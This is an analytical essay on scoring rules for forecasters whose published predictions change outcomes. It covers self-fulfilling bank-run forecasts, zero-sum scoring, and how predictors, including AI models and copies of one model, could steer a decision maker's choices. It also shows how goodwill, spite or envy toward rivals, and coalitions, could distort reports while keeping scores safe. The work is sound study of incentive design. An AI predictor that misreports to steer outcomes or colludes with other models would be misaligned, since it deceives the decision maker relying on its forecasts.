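Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 0.5, most depositors leave their money where it is, and the probability of a run is 0.06. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, depositors hurry to withdraw, and the probability is 0.96. Only 0.06 and 0.96 are fixed points, meaning forecasts that are still correct after they are published. Publishing a forecast of 0.3, for example, makes the probability 0.06.

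Oesterheld and colleagues give a smooth version of the bank run, in which

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The one at 0.6 is unstable because the public's reaction to a forecast on either side of it moves the probability further away. A forecast of 0.5, for example, produces a probability of 0.476, and a forecast of 0.7 produces 0.718.

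A continuous f always has at least one fixed point. It has exactly one if a change in the forecast always moves the probability by less than some fixed fraction of that change. Economists in the 1950s, Franco Modigliani among them, used fixed-point theorems to show that a forecast can influence an event and still be right about it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) adds that one can always find such forecasts efficiently. It also notes that calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, does not measure steering. A newspaper that always prints 0.96 and is followed by runs 96% of the time is as well calibrated as one that always prints 0.06 and is followed by runs 6% of the time.

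### What an ordinary score favours

Under an ordinary accuracy score, a predictor expects to score better by forecasting the bank run than by forecasting calm. Its expected Brier score at a fixed point p is −p(1 − p), which is −0.0564 at 0.06 and −0.0384 at 0.96. (The figures for this bank are new calculations.) With stakes of k, the predictor gains 0.018k by causing the run, only because the run is slightly more certain than the calm.

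Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point that lies between others never has the highest expected score. With two outcomes, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore always the lowest or the highest one. In their bank example, the forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected score of −0.09, while 0.6 has an expected score of −0.24.

The score favors the more harmful forecast here, but a dislike of bank runs can outweigh it. If each run lowers the predictor's utility by w, publishing the calm forecast of 0.06 is worth 0.9w to it, because the probability of a run falls by 0.9. It therefore publishes that forecast if w is greater than 0.02k. A weaker preference for or against runs would not change which forecast it publishes.

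### Zero-sum scoring leaves the choice open

Hudson has also applied zero-sum scoring to unconditional forecasts, in results he left out of the published paper. In his sequential set-up, the designer picks one predictor in advance to publish its report. The other predictors see that report before making their own, which stay hidden until the outcome has occurred and so cannot influence it.

Once p is public, every rival knows that the probability is f(p) and does best to report exactly that. The rivals' errors are then zero, and under the Brier rule the publishing predictor has an expected score of

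−k(p − f(p))².

This is zero at a fixed point and negative everywhere else. Hudson's theorem follows: if a fixed point exists, all predictors report the same one in every equilibrium, and if there are several, no predictor prefers one to another.

The publishing predictor no longer gains 0.018k from causing the run, but its score also gives it no reason to avoid one. Suppose it would earn one dollar from a run, and the stakes are a billion dollars. Its expected score is zero at both fixed points, but publishing 0.96 instead of 0.06 raises its expected earnings by 90 cents, so it publishes 0.96. Raising the stakes to a trillion dollars makes no difference, because publishing 0.96 still doesn't lower its expected score.

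The rivals cannot prevent this, even if they have savings in the bank. The public has already seen the forecast by the time the rivals report, so the rivals can only choose whether to predict the run correctly. Adding more rivals does not change this. In this set-up, only the publisher's preference between outcomes matters.

Hudson calls the arrangement very much a second-best solution. He does not consider people's efforts to prevent predicted disasters a robust reason to expect that bad outcomes will rarely be fixed points. Depositors who read that a bank run is coming, for instance, protect themselves by withdrawing their money, which makes the run more likely.

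Choosing the publisher by lot to dilute its power can make honest reporting unstable. Hudson shows that, for any fixed point other than equal probabilities for all outcomes, there is a continuous f under which that point is not an equilibrium when the published report is chosen at random. In the bank example, suppose two predictors report at the same time, a coin decides whose report appears, and both plan to report 0.06. If one reports 0.5 instead and wins the toss, the probability of a run jumps to 0.96. Its own error is then 0.46 and its rival's is 0.9, so it gains about 0.60k. If it loses the toss, the probability stays at 0.06 and it loses about 0.19k. On average, it gains about 0.20k by deviating. A report just under 0.5 breaks an agreement on 0.96 in the same way. A designer who wants stable, accurate forecasts therefore has good reason to name the publisher in advance, but doing so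 lets that predictor choose between the fixed points.

The exact tie also depends on all predictors knowing f. Suppose the rivals wrongly believe that an alarming forecast leads to a run with probability 0.90, when the true figure is 0.96. The publisher then gains 0.06² × k = 0.0036k by causing the run, and will do so unless it values avoiding a run at more than 0.004k. In this case the stakes matter, and raising them makes the run more likely. Small differences in knowledge would probably break most ties in practice, but not necessarily in the public's favour.

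Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that reach a fixed point without any predictor choosing it. The simplest publishes a forecast, observes the resulting probability, publishes that as the next forecast, and repeats. In their bank example, the forecasts lead to 0.1 if they start below 0.6 and to 0.9 if they start above it. The starting value therefore determines the outcome for the bank, whereas under zero-sum scoring the publisher's preference determines it. Whether a trained AI predictor would have such a preference depends on what its training does not select for or against.

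### Bending a single fixed point

A unique fixed point leaves nothing to select, but a predictor with an outcome preference can still publish a number slightly away from it. Take the linear case

f(p) = c + bp,

where b, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast moves the outcome. Chan's model of influence has the same form. The only fixed point is p* = c/(1 − b). The calculations below are new and use Hudson's sequential set-up with the Brier rule.

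Suppose the publisher values the event at w and raises its forecast by δ above p*. The probability of the event rises by bδ, which is worth wbδ to the publisher. The forecast is now off by δ − bδ = (1 − b)δ, which costs k(1 − b)²δ². The difference between gain and cost is largest at

δ = wb / [2k(1 − b)²],

as long as this keeps the forecast between 0 and 1. With b = 0.5, w = 0.1 and k = 1, the forecast moves by 0.1 and the probability of the event by 0.05. If c is 0.3, for example, the fixed point is 0.6. The publisher reports 0.7, the true probability becomes 0.65, and its rivals report 0.65. The publisher gives up 0.0025 in score for an outcome shift worth 0.005.

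Here, doubling the stakes k halves the distortion. Under an ordinary Brier score, a larger k would not reduce the distortion for a predictor that cares only about its score, because it multiplies the gain from a more predictable world along with the penalty for error. In the same example, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, such a predictor does best by reporting a probability of 1. The true probability is then 0.8, and its expected score is −0.20 instead of the −0.24 it would get at the fixed point.

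Oesterheld and colleagues find that when the response is linear with a slope b of at most one half, the best report can be off by as much as b/2 under the Brier rule and about 0.22b under the logarithmic rule. They also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. Under the quadratic rule, the best report's average straight-line distance was 0.10 from the true distribution and 0.15 from the fixed point.

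Other proper rules can reduce this error. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired, if there is a known limit on how steeply f can rise. These rules have to penalize the same misreport vastly more at some probabilities than at others. That would make them impractical for paying human experts and could make an AI model inaccurate wherever the penalties are small. When there are several fixed points, the rules still favour the lowest or the highest. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point for every f within the limit.

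Zero-sum scoring avoids these problems for a predictor without outcome preferences. For one that has them, the protection depends heavily on b. Moving the probability by x requires an error of x(1 − b)/b in the published forecast, so the cost is

k·x²·[(1 − b)/b]².

The table shows what it takes to move an outcome by 5 percentage points. The last column gives the stakes needed to stop a publisher that values the event at $1 million from moving the outcome more than 5 points.

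| b | Change in the published forecast | Error in the published forecast | Stakes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | $0.625 million |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | $10 million |
| 0.8 | 0.063 | 0.013 | $160 million |
| 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.006 | $810 million |
| 0.99 | 0.051 | 0.0005 | $98 billion |

As b approaches 1, any forecast comes close to making itself true, so exaggerating it creates almost no error. When b equals 1 and c is zero, every forecast is a fixed point, and a publisher with any preference can move the event to certainty or impossibility with no score penalty.

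Forecasts that make the predicted outcome less likely are much harder to exploit. For example, a warning of a water shortage may lead people to save water, which makes b negative. A publisher that wants a shortage would have to understate the risk, and its error would always be larger than the change it achieved. With b = −0.5 and the same w and k as before, the probability moves by about 0.006, one ninth of the shift at b = 0.5.

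### Loosely described actions

Conditional predictions remove this influence only if the description of the action specifies everything the forecast could affect. In Hudson's restaurant example, the action specifies the restaurant but not the dish, so a professor who reads that they will not enjoy the meal may order something cheap. The forecast for that restaurant therefore has its own f, and possibly several fixed points.

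The optimistic rule gives some protection. Suppose a forecast below 0.5 leads the professor to order a cheap dish, which they enjoy with probability 0.3, while a higher forecast leads them to a better dish, which they enjoy with probability 0.8. If both predictors report 0.3, either can report 0.8 instead. The professor follows the higher forecast and orders the better dish, and the predictor that switched gains 0.5² × k = 0.25k. Competition therefore tends to lift the forecast to the fixed point that the professor likes best. (This example and the next two calculations are new.)

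Zero-sum scoring doesn't push predictors toward one self-fulfilling forecast over another when the decision maker likes the outcomes equally. Suppose a diner who cares only about the average rating of the meal asks what will happen if they have pizza. The pizza at a chain restaurant always deserves four stars, while the pizza at an independent one is equally likely to deserve three or five. A forecast of exactly four stars sends the diner to the chain, and a forecast split evenly between three and five sends them to the independent. Either forecast is accurate once the diner follows it, and both average four stars. If the predictors disagree, the diner follows whichever forecast their tie-breaking rule favors, and the other predictor does best by making the same forecast. A predictor that wins ties and even slightly prefers the chain can therefore send the diner there without lowering its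 own score.

Loose descriptions can also give predictors that care only about their scores a reason to be dishonest. Suppose enjoyment at one restaurant follows the linear f, with the highest forecast as p, and both predictors report the fixed point at the same time. If one raises its forecast by δ, its own error is (1 − b)δ and its rival's is bδ, so it gains (2b − 1)k·δ². When b is above one half, this gain is positive and honest forecasts are no longer an equilibrium, because each predictor can benefit from exaggerating when the other doesn't expect it. The gain does not arise in the sequential set-up, because rivals see the published forecast first.

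Both problems shrink as the descriptions become finer, which in the linear model means a smaller b. They shrink more than proportionally. If a finer description reduces b from 0.5 to 0.1, a preference that would have moved the outcome by 5 percentage points moves it by only about 0.06 percentage points. This remedy needs a decision maker who can settle the details and then stick to them. A newspaper's readers cannot do that collectively, so the remedy offers little help with the bank run.

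Finer descriptions make the list of actions longer, and Hudson's halving search helps with long lists. In each round, the decision maker asks what will happen if the search continues in each half, and keeps the half with the better forecast. A thousand dishes take about ten rounds. The decision maker can also add detail as it goes, first choosing a cuisine, then a restaurant and finally a dish.

The procedure works because predictors can reason backwards from the last round. That round compares two single actions, so Hudson's main theorem applies and the decision maker takes the better one. In the round before, the predictors know that each pair will lead to its better action, so an honest forecast for a pair is the forecast for that action. The same reasoning extends to the full list. It requires the scores in each round to add up to exactly zero, because if every round carried a fixed bonus,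 a predictor could gain by steering the search towards a part of the list that takes more rounds. The argument also assumes that predictors have no preferences about the outcome, since a predictor that does can still change the result of any single comparison if it is willing to accept the loss in score from misreporting.

Hudson reduces the search to a single comparison by first asking one predictor which action the decision maker will take. This forecast is unconditional, and its score is not zero-sum. The decision maker then compares the named action with the set of all the others. If the predictor names an inferior action, the decision maker will choose a different one after the comparison, and the forecast will be wrong. But if two actions are equally good and the decision maker has no fixed way of breaking the tie, naming either one could cause the decision maker to choose it, so the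 predictor's slight preference would again be enough to determine the outcome.

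## Predictors that care about a rival's reward

A predictor may not mind which action the decision maker takes but still care how its rival does, as well as about its own score. Fehr and Charness (2024) review the experimental evidence on people and conclude that a large majority have some kind of social preference, meaning they are not purely self-interested. Whether AI models favour other models is a separate empirical question.

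Wanting a rival to get a good zero-sum score does little harm to forecasts by itself, but a predictor that wants its rival to be accurate again prefers a predictable world. The calculations below are new except where the text credits a source. They use the earlier example (0.5 for A, 0.2 for B) with the Brier score and the optimistic rule.

### Goodwill and spite towards a rival's score

Suppose predictor 1 puts a weight of a on its rival's reward. If a is 0.5, a dollar for the rival is worth as much to it as 50 cents of its own. With two predictors, the rival's zero-sum score is the negative of predictor 1's score, so

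U_1 = k·S_1 + a·k·S_2 = (1 − a)·k·S_1.

As long as the weight a on the rival's reward is below 1, it changes only the effective stakes, so Hudson's theorem still holds in full. The stakes are lower when a is positive (goodwill) and higher when it is negative (spite). For example, a predictor with a = −0.5 loses 1.5 times as much from each misreport as one that is indifferent to its rival.

At a = 1, the predictor values the rival's reward as much as its own. The two rewards then cancel whatever it reports, so even a very slight outcome preference determines its forecast, however high the stakes. Above 1, the predictor gains utility by losing to its rival. With a = 1.5 and an honest rival, its best strategy is to report certainty for B. The decision maker takes B, the forecast is off by 0.8, and the predictor loses 0.64k to its rival.

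This means that Hudson's suggestion of using copies of one model as the predictors also requires each copy to value its own score more than its twin's, which a model that regarded its copies as itself would not do. A similar issue arises in training. In one version of his experiments, Hudson trains a model against a "detached" copy of itself, so the training update treats the copy's forecast as a fixed number. If the update instead counted both scores equally, the model would be maximising a sum that is always zero, so it would learn nothing.

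With more than two predictors, the effect depends on how many rivals a predictor cares about. A predictor that puts the same weight a on each rival's score still has a utility of (1 − a)·k·S_1, because the rivals' scores add up to −S_1. If it favours only one friend in a group of n, its own errors reduce its utility by 1 − a/(n − 1) times the usual amount. In a group of ten, even a predictor that values its friend's reward as much as its own keeps eight ninths of its incentive to be accurate. Honest reporting by everyone remains an equilibrium. But once a exceeds 1/(n − 1), the predictor would rather its friend made no mistakes. If the friend is badly informed about some action, the predictor then has a reason to steer the decision maker away from that action, whereas an ordinary competitor would steer towards it.

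The same algebra appears in Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, applied to a market. Nine buyers bid for an object that is worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller. A buyer who loses does not prevent the sale, so the $10 of value goes to other people anyway. If a bid of x wins with probability p and the buyer puts a weight of b on other people's money, its utility is

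10b + (1 − b)·p·(10 − x).

The first term does not depend on the bid, and the second is 1 − b times what a selfish buyer would maximise. Altruistic, spiteful and selfish buyers therefore all prefer the same bids, provided that a buyer's own altruism does not affect the others' bids. When Alvin Roth and colleagues ran this market in four countries, the price reached $9.95 or $10 by the seventh round in every session.

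Levine assumes that b lies between −1 and 1, so that nobody cares more about others than about themselves. He also lets the weight depend on how kind the other person seems. This doesn't affect honesty under zero-sum scoring, because the adjusted weight in his formula also stays below 1.

### Goodwill combined with an outcome preference

Goodwill toward a rival does more harm when the predictor also wants a particular action. Overstating B moves 0.09k from the predictor to its honest rival. If the predictor values the rival's gain at half its size, its net loss from the lie is only 0.045k. It will therefore steer the decision to B once it values B at more than 0.045k.

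In general, a predictor with an outcome preference of v and a weight of a on its rival's score behaves like one that puts no weight on its rival's score and has an outcome preference of v/(1 − a). The table shows how this changes the threshold for steering and the stakes needed in the earlier supplier example, where stakes of $400 million limited the decision maker's loss from a $1 million interest to 5 percentage points. The weights −0.9, −0.22 and 0.29 are those Levine uses for spiteful, normal and altruistic players, who make up 20%, 52% and 28% of his population.

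| Weight on the rival's score | Steering to B pays if v exceeds | Stakes the supplier example needs |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.171k | $211 million |
| −0.22 | 0.110k | $328 million |
| 0 | 0.090k | $400 million |
| 0.29 | 0.064k | $563 million |
| 0.5 | 0.045k | $800 million |
| 0.9 | 0.009k | $4 billion |

Levine's figures are rough. He chose the two negative weights from the middle of a range that fits bargaining experiments with small sums of money, and based the positive one on the last move of a different game. The average weight in his population is −0.21, which suggests that a decision maker who hires strangers gets slightly more protection than the selfish model predicts. This may not hold for friends and colleagues.

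The adjustment also applies to self-fulfilling forecasts. When there is only one fixed point, a publisher that puts a weight of 0.5 on its rivals' scores moves it twice as far as before. When there are several, the weight makes no difference, because the publisher could already choose among them without lowering its score.

Goodwill towards a rival can even make a predictor bid higher against it. Suppose the supporter of B values B at 0.17k and the supporter of A values A at 0.29k. Without goodwill, A wins, because its supporter is willing to bid up to 0.7 and the supporter of B only up to 0.6. If the supporter of B puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's score, it minds losing points to its rival only half as much, so it behaves as though B were worth 0.34k to it. It will then bid up to about 0.73, and B wins.

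That result depends on the supporter of B caring about its opponent's score but not about whether its opponent gets what it wants. If it also gives a weight of 0.5 to its opponent's preference for A, getting B lowers its utility by 0.145k. This leaves a net preference for B of 0.025k, too little to justify a lie that lowers its utility by 0.045k, so it reports honestly and A wins.

### Goodwill towards a rival's accuracy

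People who wish a colleague well may want the colleague's forecasts to be accurate, rather than thinking in terms of relative scores. Suppose predictor 1 puts its weight a on the rival's raw accuracy score, before the subtraction. If both predictors report honestly, the rival's expected accuracy score is 0.09k higher when the decision maker takes B. Predictor 1's own zero-sum score is zero either way, so it prefers B by 0.09ak.

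Zero-sum scoring removes a predictor's preference for predictable outcomes, but caring about a rival's reward restores it. Raising the stakes does not help, because this preference and the penalty for lying both grow in proportion to k. A designer can produce the same effect by accident, for example by adding a team bonus for overall accuracy to a zero-sum score.

A single well-wisher with an honest rival still has to overstate B to get it chosen, which costs 0.09k. In this example the lie pays only if a is above 1. Other pairs of actions are easier to exploit. If A succeeds with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.35, overstating B costs just 0.0025k, while the rival's expected accuracy rises by 0.0125k. A weight of just over 0.2 is then enough. In general, steering to the worse action pays if

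d < a·(1 − q_A − q_B),

where d is the gap between the two true probabilities, q_A and q_B. The right-hand side is positive only if the two probabilities add up to less than 1, which is when the worse action is also the more predictable one. The largest loss occurs when the worse action always fails, and equals a/(1 + a). A predictor with a weight of 0.1 might thus talk the decision maker out of an action with a 9% chance of success and into one with no chance at all, at any stakes.

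Two predictors that value each other's accuracy can do more damage. Like two predictors that both want B, they can get it chosen without losing any score by reporting just under 0.2 for A and the truth for B. If one defects by telling the truth about A, A is chosen and the defector's own score rises by 0.09k. But its rival's accuracy falls by 0.18k, half because A is harder to predict than B and half because the rival's understated report on A is now scored. Defecting is therefore unattractive if each predictor puts a weight of at least 0.5 on the other's accuracy. The decision maker loses 30 percentage points, even though neither predictor prefers B for its own sake and neither pays the other.

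Larger groups make this worse if a predictor cares about all of its rivals. With nine honest rivals, putting weight a on each one's accuracy makes B preferable by 0.81ak, so a lone predictor will accept the 0.09k loss to get B if a exceeds one ninth.

*Comparative statics of altruism and spite* finds that players who care about each other's payoffs may all end up with lower payoffs, but only at unstable equilibria. The predictors here do benefit from caring about each other's rewards, since both forecasts become more accurate. The decision maker, whose interests neither predictor has taken into account, loses.

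### Disliking unequal scores

Some people care about the gap between themselves and others, and would give up money to narrow it. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, describe such a person with two numbers, which economists usually call envy and guilt. For two people with payoffs x_1 and x_2, the first person's utility is

U_1 = x_1 − envy × max(x_2 − x_1, 0) − guilt × max(x_1 − x_2, 0).

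Guilt lies between 0 and 1 and is no greater than envy, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. The ultimatum game illustrates the scale. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In the model, the second player refuses any share below envy/(1 + 2 × envy), so someone with an envy of 0.5 refuses anything less than a quarter of the money.

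With two zero-sum predictors, the gap between the scores is always twice the winner's score. A point won therefore adds 1 − 2 × guilt to the utility of a predictor of this type, and a point lost subtracts 1 + 2 × envy.

Honest reporting remains an equilibrium, because no report has an expected score above zero against an honest rival, and neither envy nor guilt can raise the utility a predictor gets from a given score. But other equilibria appear, in which both predictors make the same wrong forecast. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and both report 0.6, so their scores are equal whatever happens. If one switches to the true 0.5, it wins 0.11k when the event fails to occur and loses 0.09k when it occurs, an average gain of 0.01k. With an envy of 0.5 and no guilt, however, the loss counts as 0.18k, so the switch lowers its utility by 0.035k on average and it prefers to keep the same wrong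 forecast as its rival.

The full range follows from small changes to a shared report r when the true probability is q. If one predictor raises its report slightly, it wins an amount proportional to 1 − r if the event happens and loses an amount proportional to r if it does not. Raising the report therefore pays only if

q·(1 − r)·(1 − 2 × guilt) > (1 − q)·r·(1 + 2 × envy).

The condition for lowering it has the same form, with the two outcomes exchanged. Neither change pays as long as the odds of the shared report are within a factor of

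L = (1 + 2 × envy) / (1 − 2 × guilt)

of the true odds, in either direction. If guilt reaches 0.5, winning brings no pleasure at all, and the predictors can settle on any number between 0 and 1.

| Envy | Guilt | Smallest share accepted in the ultimatum game | L | Stable shared reports when the truth is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0 | 20% | 1.67 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 25% | 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
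| 1 | 0 | 33% | 3 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 33% | 6 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
| 4 | 0 | 44% | 9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Fehr and Schmidt think some people have an envy as high as 4. The range is the same for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, and it does not depend on the stakes, since k multiplies gains and losses alike.

A shared error can also lead to the wrong decision. Suppose both predictors have an envy of 1 and no guilt, and both report 0.35 for A and 0.4 for B. Each number is inside the stable range for its action, so neither predictor wants to correct its forecast for B or raise its forecast for A to promote it, and the decision maker takes B. Such an equilibrium exists whenever L² is greater than the ratio of the two actions' true odds, which is 4 in this example. Unlike two predictors that both want B, these two leave evidence of their error, because they forecast a 40% chance of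 success for B and it succeeds only 20% of the time.

Nothing in the model gives the predictors an initial reason to report anything other than the truth. To do so, they need another number to coordinate on, such as last year's forecast or a published consensus, and a reason to expect each other to repeat it.

Envy differs from ordinary risk aversion. A risk-averse predictor hedges if it has other income that depends on the event, as the vaccine company did. Without such income, two risk-averse predictors with the same wrong forecast are not in equilibrium. For a small enough correction, a possible gain and a possible loss of the same size matter almost equally to them, so the correction is worth making. To an envious predictor, however, even the smallest loss matters more than a gain of the same size. Fehr and Schmidt describe the people in their model as "loss averse in social comparisons".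 Under zero-sum scoring, losing points is the same as falling behind, so a predictor that hates negative scores will behave in the same way even if it doesn't consider its rival.

Some people enjoy being ahead, which corresponds to negative guilt, and a predictor with this taste destroys the honest equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt believe such people exist but leave them out of their model because they have almost no influence on the games it covers. They do affect forecasting. Suppose a point won is worth twice as much to a predictor as a point lost, and its honest rival reports 0.5. The predictor's best reply is then 1/3 or 2/3, which are equally good because either gives it a chance to win. The pleasure of leading and the pain of trailing cancel only when they match exactly. The predictor then has the plain spite described earlier, which raises the effective stakes without distorting its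 report.

### Larger groups, and whether people compare results or chances

In markets, a little selfishness can be enough to keep concern for fairness from affecting the outcome. Fehr and Schmidt show that when several people compete to make an offer to one buyer or seller, the competitive outcome is the only equilibrium, however much they dislike inequality. No competitor can prevent an unequal result, so each tries to end up on the better side of it. In a related game, where several people decide whether to accept one person's offer, a single selfish participant is enough to produce the same result.

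Zero-sum predictors, by contrast, can prevent inequality by copying each other. Adding a third predictor that cares only about its own score will end the copying. The third predictor reports the truth about whichever action the decision maker takes. If one of the other two then moves its report from their shared error towards the truth, it will score below one predictor and above the other whatever happens. Envy and guilt then affect both outcomes equally and cancel out, so the predictor gains by reporting more accurately.

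In a larger group, one selfish predictor is not enough to remove the shared errors, because Fehr and Schmidt's version for several people averages envy and guilt over all the others. With ten predictors, five must be selfish to remove them. If none is selfish, adding members helps only a little. At an envy of 0.5, L falls from 2 for a pair to about 1.56 for a group of ten. It never falls below 1.5, so every shared report from 0.4 to 0.6 stays stable however large the group is.

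All of this assumes that predictors compare the scores they actually receive. If they compare expected scores instead, the problem disappears because Hudson's theorem applies again. An honest predictor facing a wrong rival is ahead in expectation, and as long as its guilt is below 0.5, it prefers to be further ahead, so its utility always rises with its expected score.

Hoffmann and Kolmar (2013), in *Distributional Preferences in Probabilistic and Share Contests*, argue that people compare chances. They study contests in which players spend effort to win a prize. They cite evidence that people judge a result partly by what others did to bring it about, and will accept inequality that comes from luck. But in risky versions of a game where one person divides money with another, also studied in this literature, neither comparing chances nor comparing outcomes explains people's choices on its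 own.

The pattern in their contests is the reverse of that in forecasting. When players compare chances, similar players who dislike inequality enough have a range of equilibria. When they compare results, the contest works like an ordinary one with a larger or smaller prize. The patterns differ because a contest with one prize must end unequally, so players can equalise only their chances, while two forecasters can guarantee equal results by giving the same number. The effect of inequality aversion also vanishes in contests as the number of players grows, but not among forecasters who compare results.

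Experiments on constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, offer a partial check. In *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games*, Rey Biel (2005) had 80 students without training in economics play ten such games, each with payoffs totalling £12. They chose the equilibrium action in 80% of cases, compared with 35% in a similar experiment by other researchers that used games that were not constant-sum. Rey Biel also asked about beliefs differently and used simpler payoffs, so the fixed total may not explain the whole difference.

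In half of the sessions, one combination of choices paid each player £6, and in the other half it paid one player £5 and the other £7. The change had no detectable effect on people's choices, although a £1 difference may have been too small to matter. *Equilibrium Play and Best Response in Sequential Constant Sum Games* reports that when students played the same games but moved in turn, 85% of first movers chose the equilibrium action and 85% of second movers chose the best response.

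Rey Biel's explanation is that concern about the distribution should not matter in these games as long as people care more about their own payoffs than about other people's (a < 1). His results support this, but they are much weaker evidence about shared errors, because his payoffs were certain once both players had chosen. With certain payoffs and guilt below 0.5, even an envious player simply wants more money. Envy distorts forecasts only when a more accurate report can still lose by bad luck, which could not happen in his games.

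## Deals between predictors: when collusion pays and what holds it together

Predictors can cooperate without caring about each other, as long as they can agree on their reports and share the proceeds. A group that does this is a coalition. Some coalitions collude to raise their score, and others to influence a decision. Colluding to raise a score requires members to hold different beliefs, and under zero-sum scoring the gain comes from the predictors outside the coalition. Colluding to influence a decision works even when everybody knows the truth, and the coalition gives up the least score when it includes every predictor.

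### Agreeing on a number

Suppose three forecasters think the chance of rain is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a client pays each of them one dollar minus the squared error. Honest reports earn the three a total of $1.84 if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. If all three instead report 0.4, the average of their beliefs, they earn $1.92 or $2.52. The group gains eight cents either way and can divide the money so that every member is better off. This example comes from Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*.

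Chun and Shachter (2011), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, call this arbitrage, the financial term for a profit without risk. Under the Brier rule, the gain is k times the sum of the squared distances between the members' beliefs and their average. In the rain example, that is 0.2² + 0 + 0.2² = 0.08. Two forecasters who believe 0.2 and 0.8 therefore gain nine times as much from reporting 0.5 as two who believe 0.4 and 0.6, and forecasters who already agree gain nothing.

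Simon French pointed out in 1985 that the problem affects every concave scoring rule, including the Brier and logarithmic rules. Chun and Shachter prove that, for events with two outcomes, it affects every strictly proper rule. The best number to agree on depends on the rule, but colluders can profit without finding it exactly. In *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) calculate that three forecasters with beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 make a guaranteed profit from any shared report between 0.546 and 0.637. The client therefore cannot infer the forecasters' beliefs from their reports.

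The forecasters may not know they are colluding. Chun and Shachter imagine a web portal that collects forecasts, pays each person what the client would have paid, and submits one averaged forecast for all of them. The portal makes a guaranteed profit whenever its users disagree, although it has no information of its own about the event.

Under the Brier rule, a client who only wants the simple average of the forecasts loses no information to this scheme, because the average stays the same. Any other use of the forecasts suffers, because the client sees a false consensus and can't tell which forecaster is the most accurate. Under the optimistic rule, the scheme can also change the decision. Forecasts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for an action would count as 0.6, but if the forecasters all report the agreed 0.4, the action counts as 0.4 and the decision maker may not choose it.

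Arbitrage needs some enforcement because, under a strictly proper rule, the forecaster who believes 0.2 expects to gain 0.04k by secretly reporting 0.2 while the others keep to 0.4. A portal avoids this by submitting the reports itself. Members might also lie to the coalition about their beliefs, but Chun and Shachter find that honesty can be an equilibrium. They assume a Brier-type rule, a coalition that reports its members' average and shares the gain in proportion to their weights, and members who each expect the others' average belief to match their own.

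### Why a fixed total protects only against everyone

If the scores always add up to zero, the whole group cannot raise its total by colluding. With two predictors, the only possible coalition is the whole group, so zero-sum scoring rules out arbitrage. With three or more, some can still collude to raise their combined score at the expense of the others.

Chun and Shachter show this for a close relative of the zero-sum score, in which each forecaster receives its own score minus the average of everybody's, including its own. Rescaled to the zero-sum score used here, their result is that m colluders among n predictors keep a fraction

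(n − m)/(n − 1)

of what they would gain if a client scored each of them separately. The three rain forecasters would gain 0.08k under separate scoring. On a panel of ten they keep seven ninths of this, about 0.062k. On a panel of four they keep 0.027k, and on a panel of three they keep nothing.

The fraction falls as the coalition grows because the gain comes from outsiders' scores and fewer outsiders remain. For a large panel whose members have similar information, Chun and Shachter find that the total gain is highest when half the panel colludes, but that a smaller coalition gives each member more. A new calculation shows that if the panel members' beliefs are independent draws from the same distribution, the expected total gain for a coalition of m on a panel of n is proportional to (m − 1)(n − m), and the gain per member is highest when m is about √n. On a panel of 100, the total gain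 is highest for a coalition of 50 or 51, and the gain per member is highest for a coalition of ten.

Hudson's main theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that all predictors share the same beliefs, so a coalition has no differing predictions to average. Different beliefs therefore weaken zero-sum scoring both by giving a single predictor a reason to steer the decision towards actions that its rivals misjudge and by letting coalitions raise their total score without risk.

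### Payments that rule out arbitrage

Chun and Shachter doubted that any strictly proper payment scheme could prevent arbitrage. Freeman and colleagues came close to finding one. In their scheme, a coalition's total payment depends only on the sum of its members' reports. Raising the sum increases the payment if the event happens and reduces it otherwise, so no change in the reports increases it in both cases. The scheme works only if every report stays at least ε away from 0 and 1, and small values of ε require enormous payments. With five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, the client might have to pay tens of trillions of dollars. The client can scale the payments down, but then forecasters whose average is near 0.5 earn almost nothing whatever they report. The scheme can also pay a forecaster who was certain and wrong more than one who was certain and right.

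Freeman and colleagues also consider weaker incentives, such as paying every forecaster the score of the median report. A coalition then gains only by moving the median, and any move lowers its payment under at least one outcome. Honesty is never worse than lying, and it is strictly better when a forecaster's own report is the median. However, everyone receives the same payment, so the client cannot reward good forecasters. To fix this, the client can add a bonus for being on the right side of 0.5, provided the median payment is small enough in comparison.

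Neyman and Roughgarden then found strictly proper payments that rule out arbitrage for all reports. With n forecasters, each receives

own score − (n − 1)² × score of the others' average forecast + α × probability that the others' average gave to what happened.

The scores follow the Brier rule for several outcomes, which gives figures twice as large as the two-outcome version when an event has two outcomes. The constant α must be either negative or at least 2(n − 1)² times the number of outcomes. The first two terms make a coalition's total depend only on the average of its reports. The last term makes any change to this average lower the total under at least one outcome.

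But the members may think an outcome that lowers the total is unlikely. Neyman (2024) gives an extreme case in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. Suppose three forecasters are all certain that it will rain, and α is just below zero. If they all tell the truth, each expects to earn about 0. If they all report that it certainly won't rain, each expects to earn 6. The lie would leave them worse off only if it stayed dry, which they think is impossible.

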